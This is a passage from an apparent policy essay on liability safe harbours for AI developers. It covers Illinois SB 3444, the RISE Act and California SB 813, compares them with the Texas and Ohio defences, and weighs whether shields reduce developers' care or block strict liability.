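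A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models. The agency would not have to find the models safe for the developer to qualify.

No state agency would check the protocol before an accident, so a judge would have to do so after victims sued. The shield requires the developer to publish a report when it releases the model, so it might not cover an accident with an unreleased model, like the one at Hugging Face, even if the accident were large enough to qualify. The federal testing agreement might avoid that problem.

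Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI backed the bill in April because it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local lobbying, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, so requiring intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for developers. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a weak requirement.

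In May, OpenAI disowned the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI said the company had supported the bill as a step towards national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbour. Support for the bill is hard to separate from support for the shield, because publishing the protocol and report is only a condition of the shield, not a separate requirement. According to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

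The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) has not left committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

Illinois instead passed SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Act gives victims no new right to sue. It requires the largest developers to pay for an outside audit every year from 2028, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.

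### Other safe harbours for AI

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over mistakes their models make while helping professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical descriptions of the model and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. The bill assumes that a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its advice. The doctor could catch an odd-looking dose, but not an error in a scan that no human could spot. The patient could still sue the doctor, even though the doctor might have done nothing wrong.

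California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private organisations certify AI models under the state attorney general's supervision. In an early 2025 version, a developer could defend itself against an injury or property damage claim by showing that its model was certified at the time. Expert certifiers would have an advantage over a judge reading a safety report years later, but developers could choose among them, so a certifier might attract business by being lenient. The bill did not pass in 2025. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary trial of similar organisations in May 2026, according to Transformer.

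Some state safe harbours give a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk-management standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Colorado's 2024 AI law included one, but the state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 also includes one, but that defence applies only when the state attorney general sues under the law, so it doesn't block an injured person's tort claim.

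In 2018, Ohio passed a law that gives businesses a defence when a customer claims that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a business's security programme must follow NIST's cybersecurity framework or another on the state's list. This is probably the closest working model for an AI safe harbour in tort law.

| Measure | What the company must do | Who checks | Which claims survive |
|---|---|---|---|
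| Illinois SB 3444 (did not pass) | Publish a safety protocol and a report, or use an alternative | A judge, after an accident | Intentional or reckless harm, and any harm below the threshold |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Publish technical details and known failures | A judge, after an accident | Reckless or wilful misconduct, suits against the professional, and harm outside professional use |
| California SB 813 (early 2025 version) | Get a private certificate | Certifiers under the attorney general | Claims for purely financial loss, and claims about uncertified models |
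| Texas AI law (in force) | Follow NIST's or a similar standard | The attorney general, then a judge | All ordinary tort claims |
| Ohio data law (in force) | Follow a listed security standard | A judge, after a breach | Claims that do not allege poor security |

### Would developers take more care?

Supporters of safe harbours argue that negligence law is too vague. A developer learns whether its testing was good enough only when a jury decides, perhaps years later, whereas a safe harbour can list the tests in advance. A safe harbour could also encourage disclosure. Ramakrishnan worried that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating their models, but a company would have less reason to avoid investigating if publishing the results earned it protection.

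Evidence from medicine suggests that clear duties can help if they are demanding. Frakes and Jena (2016) compared American states that changed the standard of care in malpractice suits. They found that treatment seemed to improve where the law began to require better care from doctors, and they found no sign that it got worse where the law became more lenient.

The disclosure argument is weaker now than when Cunningham introduced his bill. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that require developers to publish safety information, although the Illinois reporting duty does not start until 2028. None of these states gave up victims' claims in return. A state can therefore require the same reports without offering a shield.

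A safe harbour may also protect developers for having safety policies on paper, whether or not those policies work. Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination between 1965 and 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of an anti-discrimination policy or grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked. Judges would have even less experience assessing an AI developer's safety protocol.

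Once a company has its protection, it also saves less by preventing accidents. Suppose extra testing costs $5 million and would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the testing saves it:

1% × $2 billion = $20 million

Although the testing is well worth doing, under SB 3444 it would not reduce the liability of a developer that had published its reports, unless skipping the test was reckless or the accident fell below the threshold. If the law made the test a condition of protection, the developer would have to run it to be protected, but only because legislators had thought of it in advance. Strict liability would let the developer decide whether to test.

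Researchers disagree about how much limiting liability reduces care in practice. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages, while Frakes and Jena found no clear harm from caps. Doctors have licences and professional reputations to protect, so the findings may not carry over to AI companies. The risk that a shield will make a company less careful is greatest when nobody checks its work until after an accident, as under SB 3444.

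### If the shield comes first

A state shield would prevent that state's courts from extending strict liability to the harms it covers, because judges cannot use common law to override a valid statute. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, its supreme court could still have ruled that frontier AI development was abnormally dangerous in a case with ten deaths, but it could not have applied that ruling to a careless developer in a case with a hundred. The victims' families could have challenged the shield only under the state constitution, which the court used in 2010 to strike down caps on malpractice damages.

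The legislature could repeal its own shield, but repeal would normally help only people hurt afterwards, and the industry would fight to keep it. Opponents of strict liability can already try to defeat a new bill, and a shield would give them a second chance to block the change when the legislature voted on repeal. While the shield was in force, judges would dismiss lawsuits that might have revealed how accidents happened, leaving legislators with less evidence for changing the law.

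A federal shield would be much harder to undo. The 2005 gun law blocks state courts and largely blocks state legislatures. If Congress passed the RISE Act, no state could make a developer strictly liable for mistakes covered by the immunity, whether by court ruling or by statute. SB 3444, by contrast, would have stopped applying once Congress or a federal agency adopted overlapping requirements for developers. A federal reporting law with no liability clause could therefore have ended the Illinois shield.

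One state's shield would not bind courts applying another state's law. But judges in other states may choose to apply it, as New Jersey judges did with Michigan's protection for drug makers. An Illinois family that sued a developer in California could therefore lose because of an Illinois shield.

Whether a safe harbour blocks strict liability depends on its legal form. A milder version of the SB 813 idea would treat certification as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. That would help a developer in a negligence case but not under strict liability, so courts could still extend strict liability and legislatures could still enact it. A defence to every injury claim, like the one in the early version of SB 813, would prevent courts from applying strict liability to certified models unless the legislature first amended the defence.
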